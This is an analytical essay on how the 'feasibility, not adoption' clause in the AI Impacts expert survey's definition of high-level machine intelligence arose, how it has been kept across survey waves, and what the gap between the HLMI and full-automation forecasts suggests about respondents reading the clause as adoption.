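# The "feasibility, not adoption" wording in the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence

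## What the definition says and what each clause rules out

The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a recurring poll of AI researchers, ends with "Think feasibility, not adoption." The survey uses HLMI to mean the point at which machines can do every kind of work better than people. Under this instruction, respondents should estimate when machines could do that work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. How much the instruction affects their answers depends on the rest of the definition and the questions that follow.

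### The survey

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs ESPAI. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues, which included two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, or 17% and 15% of the people they contacted. Respondents forecast when machines will reach various milestones, from folding laundry to doing all human work, and give their views on the social effects of advanced AI and on safety research. Each person gets a random subset of the questions, so the 2023 forecast for HLMI is based on 1,714 answers.

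Each respondent sees timing questions in only one of two forms throughout the survey. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents give the number of years until they expect a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the milestone has arrived. Under the fixed-years framing, they estimate the probability that it will have arrived within given numbers of years. For HLMI, these are 10, 20 and 40 years. Most other timing questions use 50 instead of 40. Grace and colleagues attribute this difference to a mistake in an earlier survey and kept it so that results could be compared.

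Either way, a respondent ends up with three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers fit a curve to those points, the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, which starts at zero in the present and climbs towards 100%. Write $F_i(t)$ for respondent $i$'s fitted probability that HLMI arrives within $t$ years. The aggregate forecast is then the plain average of all $n$ curves:

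$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The headline year is when $F$ reaches 50%, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Someone who answers "never" contributes a curve that stays close to zero, which lowers the average by only one respondent's share. The average also doesn't show how people understood the question. If a third of respondents added twenty years for businesses to adopt the technology, the average curve would move to the right, but readers couldn't tell the reason from the curve.

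### The wording

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines HLMI at the start of its HLMI questions. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second clause, called the human-advantage clause here, is "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and its one example is "being accepted as a jury member". The definition ends with the feasibility clause, "Think feasibility, not adoption". Before giving their estimates, respondents also read the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

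"Unaided" rules out teams of people and machines. Software that helps a radiologist read scans faster does not meet the definition, however good the pair becomes, because the software has to read the scans alone. The definition does not specify whether machines still count as unaided if people build them, repair them and tell them what to do. Because "machines" is plural, a large collection of specialised systems would qualify, as would a single general one.

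"Every task" sets a very high bar, because HLMI has not arrived if people remain better or cheaper at even one task. The definition also covers physical work, and the same questionnaire has items on robots that fold laundry, assemble LEGO sets and outrun the fastest people over five kilometres of city streets. The definition doesn't specify how skilled the "human workers" are. Other items do: the benchmark is the median clothing store employee for laundry and the best human entrants for the Putnam mathematics competition. For HLMI, respondents have to choose their own benchmark, and a machine will presumably surpass the typical plumber some time before it surpasses the best one.

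The phrase "better and more cheaply" sets two conditions, and a machine must meet both. A robot surgeon with excellent results at five times the price does not qualify, and neither does a cheap one that loses more patients. The definition therefore includes cost in feasibility, whereas in ordinary speech a thing is feasible once somebody can do it at all. A laboratory demonstration does not qualify until its price drops below that of human labour.

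The definition does not specify which price the cost condition refers to. Most machines are expensive as prototypes and cheap when made by the thousand, and factories make thousands only when customers want them. The cost condition therefore depends somewhat on adoption. A respondent can avoid this by imagining what the machine would cost if it were mass-produced, which is probably the sensible reading.

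The human-advantage clause excludes only "aspects of tasks", not whole tasks. A court will not seat a machine as a juror, but respondents should not count that against HLMI. A juror also follows testimony, judges whether a witness is lying, applies the judge's instructions and argues with eleven other people, and the clause excludes none of that. HLMI therefore requires machines that can weigh the evidence better and more cheaply than jurors do, even if no machine ever enters a jury room. A hasty respondent could easily read the clause as excluding jury service altogether, and then the work of priests, nannies and professional athletes too, which would make "every task" a good deal easier to satisfy.

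"Intrinsically" is an odd word for the jury case. Juries consist of people because the law requires it, and a legislature could change the law. The example therefore looks like an obstacle to adoption, which the feasibility clause would seem to cover already. The two clauses are still worth distinguishing, because sometimes part of a service's value is that a person performs it, as with a friend's visit to a hospital bed. A machine that did everything else perfectly would still lack that part, and the human-advantage clause excludes it from the comparison. The feasibility clause covers machines that could do the whole task but aren't used.

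The feasibility clause defines neither "feasibility" nor "adoption". "Adoption" surely covers firms that are slow to buy and workers who are slow to change their habits. It is less clear whether it also covers licensing rules, union contracts, liability law and custom, since the text mentions none of them. The natural reading is that none of these delays HLMI, because machines need only be able to do the work at the required quality and price, even if the law bans their use. The clause is harder to apply when a rule affects cost. If the law requires a human supervisor beside every machine, the supervisor's wage makes the machine's work more expensive, and a respondent has to decide whether to count that wage as part of the machine's price or as a barrier to adoption.

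### The truck driver in 2026

The 2022 questionnaire lists four occupations by name: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Respondents estimate when machines will be able to take over each one entirely, and they see both clauses again, with "occupations" in place of "tasks". Driverless freight has since advanced enough to test the distinction between feasibility and adoption.

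Aurora runs trucks on American highways with nobody behind the wheel. It had five in operation in autumn 2025, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025). They had covered more than 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, according to Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), and 440,000 by June, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported no collisions that it attributes to its driving system and a target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year.

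Two hundred trucks is very few for a country where, by Paxton's figure, trucks move over 30 million tons of goods a day. At the start of October, Herger (2026) still called driverless trucks on public roads a rarity in *Aurora Driverless Tractor Trailer on I-45*. Anyone who judged by the number of driverless trucks on the road would conclude that the automation of truck driving had barely begun.

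Some of the reasons clearly concern adoption and are little evidence of whether the truck can drive itself. Most US states already permitted driverless trucks, but California did not issue its first permits to test them until August 2026. Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received those permits days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora looked forward to a new fleet that could run without a "partner-requested observer", a person who rides in the cab because a business partner wants one there.

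Other facts are harder to classify as matters of feasibility or adoption. Kodiak says its trucks drive from Dallas to Houston without the onboard safety observer taking control. It plans to stop using observers on the route by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). The delay is one of adoption if the observer is there to reassure people, but feasibility is incomplete if Kodiak cannot yet show that the truck is safe alone. Laws can also delay feasibility, because companies need roads to test on. The occupation also includes more than highway driving. Drivers inspect loads, hitch trailers and deal with weigh stations, which Aurora was still testing in the spring.

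Cost is the least settled part. Aurora expects its second generation of hardware, designed to last a million miles, to cost half as much as the first. The Chinese finance site 中财网, in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), reports that the company lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million, and that it aims to charge carriers more than $0.85 a mile for the driving system alone. Neither figure proves whether a driverless mile costs more or less than a human-driven one, because the loss includes the expense of developing the technology and the price is only a target.

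Machines can drive trucks on some routes, but the evidence does not yet show that they can do a trucker's whole job, let alone do it more cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that they become able to do the whole job more cheaply in 2029, but that carriers, courts and unions need until 2045 to let them take over. A respondent who follows the feasibility clause should answer 2029, while one who overlooks it might answer 2045. That is a difference of sixteen years for a single occupation, and the HLMI question covers every task.

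### What the text leaves open

The definition includes an instruction to think about what is feasible, but the questions below it are about what exists. The fixed-probabilities framing uses the words "a 50% probability of HLMI existing", and the fixed-years framing uses "How likely is it that HLMI exists". HLMI becoming feasible and HLMI existing need not be the same event. On one reading, HLMI exists once somebody has built machines that can do every task, even if nobody uses them. On a looser reading, it exists once somebody could build them.

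The stricter reading makes the date depend on demand, which is part of what the feasibility clause was meant to exclude. People do thousands of small, badly paid or obscure tasks, and nobody will build a machine for each one without a reason, usually that a customer wants it. The two readings would give nearly the same date if a single general system could pick up any task on request, but the dates could be decades apart if automation comes trade by trade, with special hardware for each.

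AI Impacts appears to treat "feasible" and "existing" as interchangeable. The glossary in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the fixed-probabilities framing as asking for the year by which a milestone "will be feasible", although the HLMI question under that framing uses "existing". Grace and colleagues likewise write of how soon HLMI will be "feasible" and, a few lines later, of its "arrival". This is good evidence of what the researchers meant, but respondents had only the questionnaire to go by.

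For narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a bestseller, the same questionnaire includes a test of feasibility. A task counts as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs could get it working within a year if it chose to, and respondents are told to ignore whether it would. The HLMI question has no comparable test. In the 2022 questionnaire, the HLMI questions are in the first of seven parts and the narrow tasks are in the fifth, so respondents forecast HLMI before they could have seen the test.

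Borrowing the narrow-task test's wording would not have solved every problem. That test has no general condition on cost, so a lab that could build a laundry-folding robot for a billion dollars would pass it, while HLMI requires machines to do the work more cheaply than human workers. The one-year limit makes sense for one game or one kind of translation, but it is strange when applied to all human work at once. It would be unclear whether one lab must be able to automate everything within the year, or whether it is enough that for each task some lab could.

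The definition, including the feasibility clause, appears twice more in the 2022 questionnaire, above questions where it matters whether the machines are used. One set concerns an intelligence explosion, a rapid feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that global technological improvement then speeds up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty. Machines that can do research won't speed it up until they are used, so any delay in adoption counts against the two years, and a respondent who takes the definition literally should lower the two-year estimate. In 2023 the median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. Slow adoption would produce a gap like that, but so would slow experiments or scarce computing power. A third question in the set presents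 an argument that begins from AI systems that "do nearly all research and development", which requires the systems to be in use and not merely feasible.

The other set is about whether HLMI will be good or bad for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. A slow start matters less over so long a period, but a refusal to use the machines would matter a great deal. Under the feasibility clause, HLMI could exist even if societies largely declined to use it. A respondent who thought this likely would probably put the weight on "more or less neutral", which received a median of 20% in 2023. A respondent who expected machines to take over all work and the gains and harms to cancel out would probably do the same.

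## How the wording arose and how it was kept from 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results. Their definition had neither the feasibility clause nor the human-advantage clause. Grace's team added both clauses when they rewrote the definition for the first ESPAI in 2016.

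### The definition of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers, received 170 replies to their questionnaire, which began by defining an HLMI as a machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical ...". The respondents were participants in conferences the two had organised or hosted, members of the Greek association for AI, and some of the field's hundred most cited authors.

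The two wanted to define HLMI by what it could do, because it is unclear what counts as intelligence or whether anyone can measure it. They avoided "human-level" because it tends to provoke objections. They made up a new term because "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the survey to particular groups.

Two terms in the definition still caused some trouble. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people do. Neither problem concerns adoption. "Can carry out" already refers to ability, so a careful reader had no reason to think the definition required employers to adopt the technology.

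Other parts of their questionnaire survive almost word for word in ESPAI, including the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption" and the five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The word "exist" also comes from their questionnaire. They asked by what year respondents saw a given probability "for such HLMI to exist", which was a natural verb because their HLMI was a machine. In 2016 the team redefined HLMI as a state of affairs but kept the verb. The awkward fit between the feasibility clause and a question about HLMI "existing" therefore looks like a result of putting a new instruction above an old question.

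### What the 2016 team changed

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues consulted all the earlier surveys of AI experts and based their definition on Müller and Bostrom's, according to the supplement to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), their paper on the 2016 survey. They kept little of the original text. They replaced "most human professions" with "every task", "at least as well as" with "better", the typical human with "human workers", and the single machine with "unaided machines". They also added the cost condition and the two clauses.

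Grace writes in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that the team rewrote the definition partly because it feared people had taken the earlier one to mean "a relatively low level of performance". According to the supplement, the new definition is "more demanding" and was meant to capture what people usually mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI".

Concern about setting the bar too low explains "every" and "better", but not the two clauses, because both are exemptions that make HLMI easier to reach. AI Impacts does not seem to have explained either clause in the 2016 publications or those from later waves.

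The stricter wording probably made the clauses necessary. A respondent in 2012 could treat jurors and priests as exceptions to "most professions", but under "every task", one job that only a human can hold would postpone HLMI forever. The cost condition causes a similar problem, since "more cheaply than human workers" makes people think of firms deciding whom to hire, and then of when firms will actually adopt the machines. The clauses would prevent both readings. The team developed its questions through interviews with machine learning researchers, so an interviewee may have brought up juries. This explanation is guesswork, but in the same questionnaire's test for narrow tasks, the team also told respondents to ignore whether a lab would choose to build the system, so the feasibility clause was not an isolated addition.

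The supplement also concludes from the rewrite that earlier surveys should, other things being equal, give earlier dates, because they often set a lower bar. This argument covers only the changes that make HLMI harder to achieve. The feasibility clause moves the date earlier for anyone who would otherwise have allowed time for adoption.

### The questionnaires, wave by wave

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the definition three times, each time with both clauses, above the timing questions, the intelligence explosion questions and the question on long-run impact. The file's name begins "16-05-17", which looks like the date 17 May 2016, two weeks after the first responses came in. AI Impacts notes that a few early respondents may have seen a slightly different version of the question on technological speed-up, but mentions no earlier version of the HLMI definition.

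Some respondents forecast the timing of full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when every occupation is fully automatable, instead of HLMI. They read both clauses above the four named occupations. They then had to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable, a question that included the reminder "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption." The definition of FAOL came next and refers to machines that "could be built" to do the work. The FAOL group therefore read the instruction twice before giving its main forecast, while the HLMI group read it once.

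The 2022 questionnaire has the same definition in the same three places, and the same reminder. AI Impacts describes almost all the questions as identical to those of 2016. Among the changes, a question about computing costs over "the last 10 years" now refers to "the last n years", and a note that certain Atari games "have posed problems" for a well-known AI system now reads "initially posed problems". The researchers also added questions about human extinction. They were updating out-of-date wording, and evidently did not think the HLMI definition needed updating.

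The results section of AI Impacts' page on the 2023 survey prints the HLMI question in full, and its clauses match those of 2016 and 2022 word for word. The team was willing to edit definitions that year, since it added work on reducing bias in AI models to the examples in its definition of "AI safety research", but it left this one unchanged. It also changed some of the order and flow of the questions, so respondents in 2023 may have reached the HLMI question through a different sequence of questions.

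The 2024 wave is harder to check because neither its questionnaire nor its results seem to be public. The best evidence on its wording is Grace's statement in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey has used "almost entirely identical questions every year". She gives small updates to task descriptions and new questions as examples of exceptions. The clauses are therefore very probably unchanged. However, her examples don't cover the revised definition of safety research, so she might also have left out an edit as small as dropping a four-word sentence.

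On 30 July 2025, Grace replied to AlexChalk's (2025) forum question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon. The FAQ, which AI Impacts dates to 31 October 2025, lists them as "coming soon!" People were still waiting in March 2026, and the results do not appear to have come out since.

The new survey described last month in Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, is probably not an ESPAI survey. More than half of the AI researchers it questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but ESPAI's 2023 question on the pace of progress ran from "much slower" to "much faster" and had no option to stop.

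### How the publications print the definition

As far as the records show, respondents saw the clauses every time, but readers of the results often did not. The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues defines HLMI with the first sentence alone, and neither clause appears in the main text or the supplement. The journal version, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), has the same short definition. Both versions also define FAOL without the clauses.

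This paper was the survey's most prominent publication and, according to Grace in the FAQ, the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. It gave readers a few hints that the forecasts were about feasibility. The definition of FAOL includes the phrase "could be built", and a note in the supplement describes the occupation questions as asking when automation "would become feasible". Other sentences suggest the forecasts were about adoption. The sentence just before the HLMI definition is about the social consequences "if all tasks were more cost effectively accomplished by machines", which describes machines already doing the work. The abstract gives a 50% chance of "automating all human jobs in 120 years". The paper did little to keep readers from mistaking these forecasts for dates of mass replacement of workers.

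The January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey is much clearer. Grace and colleagues include both clauses for HLMI and for occupations, with the feasibility clause in italics, and the abstract refers to occupations "becoming fully automatable". Their HLMI definition opens with "is achieved when", as in the 2017 paper, while respondents read "Say we have", which means the same. It is unclear whether respondents also saw italics, because AI Impacts warns that its 2016 printout is formatted differently from the survey people took. The October 2025 journal version again includes the clauses in both definitions.

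AI Impacts' web pages word the definition differently, and the 2023 page gives two versions. Its list of definitions describes HLMI in one line without the clauses, while the full question further down includes them.

| Publication | HLMI definition | FAOL definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 results page | both clauses | none printed |
| Grace and colleagues, 2017 paper | no clauses | no clauses |
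| Grace and colleagues, 2018 journal version | no clauses | no clauses |
| AI Impacts, 2022 results page | both clauses | none printed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 page, list of definitions | no clauses | no clauses |
| AI Impacts, 2023 page, results section | both clauses | no clauses |
| Grace and colleagues, 2024 preprint | both clauses | both clauses |
| Grace and colleagues, 2025 journal version | both clauses | both clauses |

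This affects what people think the forecasts are about, but not the forecasts themselves, because respondents answered the questionnaire rather than the paper. The questionnaires and the two most recent papers are reliable sources for quoting the definition.

### What constant wording can and cannot show

The main benefit of keeping the wording fixed is that answers can be compared across surveys. The aggregate forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a change in definition cannot explain the shift. Zhang and colleagues reworded the definition in their 2019 survey, and AI Impacts notes that much of their data is therefore not directly comparable. In 2022, AI Impacts also recontacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey. Those who took part received questions they had answered before, so the same people's answers to the same wording can be compared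 over time.

Some simple algebra shows the limits of this. Let $R_w$ be the number of years until HLMI that a wave reports. Let $T_w$ be the number it would report if every respondent set adoption aside, and $\delta_w$ the extra years that come from respondents who don't. Then, roughly,

$$R_w = T_w + \delta_w$$

and the change between two waves is

$$R_{2023} - R_{2022} = (T_{2023} - T_{2022}) + (\delta_{2023} - \delta_{2022})$$

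If people misread the clause to the same extent both times, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is sound. But $\delta$ drops out whether it is half a year or thirty years, so the comparison can't measure its size or the clause's effect. Measuring that effect would require knowing how large $\delta$ would be without the clause, and the published records show no group of respondents who got the same definition with that sentence removed.

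Constant wording also doesn't guarantee a constant $\delta$. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a researcher who had hardly thought about AI adoption in summer 2022 had seen a great deal of it by October 2023. That might have made feasibility easier to distinguish from adoption, or it might have made adoption harder to ignore. The wider range of venues in 2023 probably matters less, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions.

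The one clear change of wording in this line of surveys came in 2016. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the 2016 respondents gave 2057 when asked in the same format. This seventeen-year gap is of almost no use for estimating the feasibility clause's effect, because the definition also became more demanding when the clauses were added. The higher standard should push the date later, while the clauses should push it earlier. The two surveys also had different respondents. Among Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors, perhaps the closest match to the people Grace's team surveyed, the median was 2050, which reduces the gap to seven years.

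The questionnaires had one place where respondents could say how they understood the clause, an optional box after the HLMI questions for comments on their "interpretation of this question". A random subset of respondents saw it, apparently about a tenth in 2016. AI Impacts sorted and counted the 2016 answers to a different written question, on common misunderstandings of AI research, but it gives no such count for the comments on interpretation.

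## What the randomized comparisons and question testing show

No wave of ESPAI is known to have asked the HLMI question without the feasibility clause, so nobody has measured the clause's effect directly. This is true of 2016, 2022 and 2023, and probably of 2024, because the team keeps its questions almost identical. AI Impacts has published the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

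In 2023, Grace and colleagues could easily have tested the effect of "Think feasibility, not adoption" by dropping it for a random half of the HLMI group. They ran similar comparisons on two other questions. They gave a random group of respondents a definition of AI safety research with one extra example, and the answers did not differ significantly from those to the old definition (p = 0.564, 1,329 answers in all). They gave another random group a question about human extinction with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

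### One event, two questions

The nearest substitute is a comparison that has been in the survey since 2016. AI Impacts randomly gives some respondents the HLMI question and others the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). The two groups should therefore hold similar views, and any large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

Both groups read both clauses, but the full automation of labor (FAOL) group first answers questions about individual jobs. Respondents in that group estimate when the four named occupations could be automated. They then name an occupation they expect to be among the last and estimate when it could be automated, with a reminder to consider feasibility. Finally, they estimate when FAOL itself will be reached.

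The FAOL definition refers to machines that could "carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people, and "the task" there means a whole occupation. In the 2022 questionnaire AI Impacts also labelled the block "HLMI via jobs". The team evidently thought of it as another way of asking for the same date. The aggregate forecasts for a 50% chance look nothing like the same date:

| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
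|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2023 row is based on 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). The gap is narrower at 10% probability, which the 2023 forecasts reach in 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

An average of curves can land far in the future because of a minority who expect the event in a thousand years or never. The gap does not depend on them, though, because it also appears in the plain medians that AI Impacts published for 2016:

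| Milestone (2016) | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| HLMI | 40 | 10% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| Occupation named as among the last | 100 | 0% |

Each respondent saw only one framing, so the two columns come from different people. In the second column, HLMI is a thousand times as likely as FAOL.

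### Why the order is puzzling

Let $t_k$ be the year in which machines can first do task $k$ better and more cheaply than people. HLMI requires every task, while FAOL requires only the tasks that make up somebody's occupation. If occupations are nothing more than bundles of tasks, then

$$T_{\text{HLMI}} = \max_{k \,\in\, \text{all tasks}} t_k \;\geq\; \max_{k \,\in\, \text{tasks in occupations}} t_k = T_{\text{FAOL}}$$

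and the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI. Respondents had it the other way round. In 2016 they even expected HLMI ten years before machines could replace AI researchers, although AI research is one of the things HLMI includes.

The seventy-year gap is hard to explain by saying that a job is more than its tasks. A hospital with a machine for each thing a nurse does might still need someone to notice which of them a patient needs next, but noticing is also a task, so "every task" should include it. Explaining the whole gap this way would require a very demanding definition of an occupation. Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is "debatable", but they still find the gap surprising and write that they do not know what causes it.

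The wording of the two questions doesn't explain the gap either. "Could be built" is a looser condition than HLMI "existing", and the FAOL group reads the feasibility instruction twice. If respondents had followed the wording exactly, the FAOL forecasts would have been earlier.

### Jobs first, science undisturbed, hands required

Respondents in the FAOL group think about particular jobs before giving their main answer, which could well make them more cautious. Someone asked about "every task" may picture typical tasks, whereas someone who has just named the job they think is hardest to automate has a specific obstacle in mind. The 2016 medians fit this explanation fairly well, since the median for FAOL was 90 years, close to the 100 years for the named occupation. But the FAOL median is ten years too early, because all occupations cannot be automated before the last one is. Unless many people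 answered only one of the two questions, some of them gave contradictory dates.

Naming a hardest job cannot fully explain the later dates, because respondents gave a date for "AI researcher" before they had to name anything, and that date was already later than the HLMI group's. Thinking about any specific job may be enough to make respondents give later dates. The team could test this by asking the HLMI group to name a hardest task first, but it has not reported doing so.

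Only the HLMI group reads the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents were free to allow for wars and depressions. It is possible to work out how much disruption they would have had to expect. Let $h$ be the chance of HLMI by some date if science is undisturbed, $f$ the chance of FAOL by that date, and $d$ the chance of a disruption before then. Suppose, as the extreme case, that a disruption rules out FAOL altogether. Since FAOL should come no later than HLMI,

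$$f \geq (1-d)\,h \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d \geq 1 - \frac{f}{h}$$

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, tabulates the raw 2023 answers. For twenty years ahead, the mean probability was 34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL, which makes $d$ about 65%. The 2016 medians would make it 99.9%. Applying the formula to averages is rough, but researchers would have to be very pessimistic to think science more likely than not to suffer a major disruption within twenty years. The missing assumption may account for some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

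In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may think of physical work when they imagine automating occupations but not when they imagine automating tasks. HLMI includes physical work, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *AI Impacts Survey*, but respondents could still have overlooked it because the term "machine intelligence" brings software to mind.

Respondents didn't regard physical work as the hardest to automate, which counts against this explanation. In 2016 they expected truck drivers and surgeons to be automatable decades before AI researchers. In 2023 they gave 17 years for a machine to install the wiring in a new home, 19 for one to research and write a good machine learning paper, and 22 for one to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. When the 2023 respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last automated, the most common categories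 were computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), some of whom do work with their hands, and management (49). If respondents had expected plumbers and electricians to delay FAOL, we would expect those jobs to be near the top of that list.

### Reading FAOL as adoption

The suggestion that matters most for the feasibility clause is that some people may have taken FAOL to require adoption, "contrary to the question wording". Grace and colleagues make this suggestion in the same sentence of the preprint, based on their "experience with question testing". Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ that trial respondents in question testing take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means and how they are working out an answer.

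This is good evidence that people can misread the question this way, but poor evidence of how often they do. The preprint does not give the number of people tested or quote any of them. It is also unclear when the testing took place. AI Impacts describes several rounds of interviews for the 2023 survey, with computer science graduate students and others, but those were about new questions, and the FAOL question dates from 2016. But people who have to explain their answers to a researcher probably read more carefully than people rushing through a fifteen-minute survey, so a mistake that turns up in testing is likely to turn up in the survey too.

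Respondents could easily mistake the question about feasibility for one about adoption. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody works, and the fixed-years framing asks how likely it is that this "will happen", although it only has to be possible. The phrase "will happen" can't be the main cause of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the gap also appears in the fixed-probabilities version, which doesn't use the phrase. In that version, the median 2023 respondent gave 20 years for an even chance of HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

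In 2016 the FAOL group's medians were 35 years later than the HLMI group's for a 10% chance and 50 years later for a 50% chance. The differences were the same in 2023, even though both groups' dates had become much earlier. An adoption delay would produce this pattern, and it looks as if people answering about FAOL take their date for the technology and add a few decades. But people like round numbers, the pattern breaks down at 90%, and the aggregate gap jumped to 104 years at one point between 2016 and 2023. People could just as well be adding the decades for the hardest jobs to become feasible to automate.

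The distribution of the answers is more telling. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' fitted curves give to FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The HLMI answers showed no split this strong at any date. Because respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, researchers who disagree that sharply about the technology should have been in both groups. Something in the FAOL question therefore apparently divides people. It would have this effect if some respondents read it as being about what machines could do and others as being about what employers will let them do.

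Other factors would have the same effect. Some respondents may have ignored the human-advantage clause and decided that no machine could ever be a priest or a novelist. Others may believe that a few whole jobs are beyond machines, but think of those jobs only when the question is about jobs. The fixed-years framing also produces much later dates than the fixed-probabilities framing, so pooling the two would tend to widen the spread of answers.

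The dates for single occupations are evidence against the idea that respondents were predicting widespread adoption. In 2016 the median forecast was ten years for truck driving and thirteen and a half for retail sales. That is a short time even to invent the machines, and it leaves hardly any time for trucking companies and shops to buy them. People who ignored the clause when they reached FAOL must mostly have followed it when answering the occupation questions a page earlier, or else expected adoption to be very quick. It is quite possible that they followed it earlier and then ignored it, because the definition containing the clause comes at the start of the block and the reminder is attached to the last-occupation question, not to FAOL.

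The October 2025 journal version leaves out both suggestions that came from question testing. Grace and colleagues keep the series of occupations and the assumption about science, and add that participants may see tasks and occupations as "less closely connected" than the definitions imply. They don't explain the cut, which may reflect doubts about informal evidence or only a shortage of space. Nothing in the journal version contradicts the earlier remark.

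Even if the remark is right, it concerns the HLMI forecast only indirectly. The gap shows how much more delay the FAOL group added than the HLMI group did, so any adoption time that both groups added cancels out. But if two instructions failed to keep adoption out of the FAOL answers, one instruction probably didn't keep it out of every HLMI answer.

### How far wording alone can move a date

Respondents' dates also shift with wording unrelated to adoption. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 50% chance within 17 years under the fixed-probabilities framing and within 34 years under the fixed-years framing, for the same definition. The estimate rises nearly fourfold from HLMI to FAOL, from 24 years to 93. That increase is too large to dismiss as an ordinary framing effect, but two such effects multiplied together would produce roughly that increase, and the FAOL block differs from the HLMI block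 in several ways at once.

Short additions to a question don't always change the answers. The extra example of safety research had no measurable effect, and the median chance of extinction was 5% with or without "within the next 100 years". The feasibility clause would likewise make no difference to a respondent who had never thought of adoption. The available comparisons therefore don't settle whether the clause has almost no effect on the forecast or moves it by decades.

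Another survey question asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. It did not mention tasks or jobs in general. In 2023, extending that pace gave a median of 19 years to human-level performance, much closer to the HLMI figure than to the FAOL one. This is some evidence that the HLMI date better reflects what respondents believe about the technology, but it is limited because each person judged a single research area and the question set no condition on cost.

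### What respondents wrote

The most direct evidence would be respondents' explanations in the optional comment boxes. In 2022, these boxes followed both the HLMI and FAOL questions. A comment such as "I assumed unions would hold this up for thirty years" would show that the respondent had overlooked the "feasibility, not adoption" clause.

AI Impacts has released an anonymised dataset of the 2023 responses, but its results page does not analyse comments on interpretation, and Adamczewski analyses only the numerical responses. Analysing the comments should not be difficult, since the team has already sorted the 2023 written answers about which occupations would be last to become fully automatable into standard job categories. Comments from the FAOL group would be the place to start, although people who fill in an optional box are not a random sample, and those who misread a question seldom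 realise it.

### Whether to pool the two questions

How to use the two dates depends on which explanation for the gap one accepts. Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two framings of one question and merges them with equal weight. With his other changes, mainly taking the median of respondents' curves instead of the mean, the combined forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. He is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement.

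His main reason is that readers pick one number anyway, and they pick the earlier one. He checked the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts had earlier admitted to the same habit in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which says that its headline figure of 37 years "biasedly" leaves out the FAOL answers.

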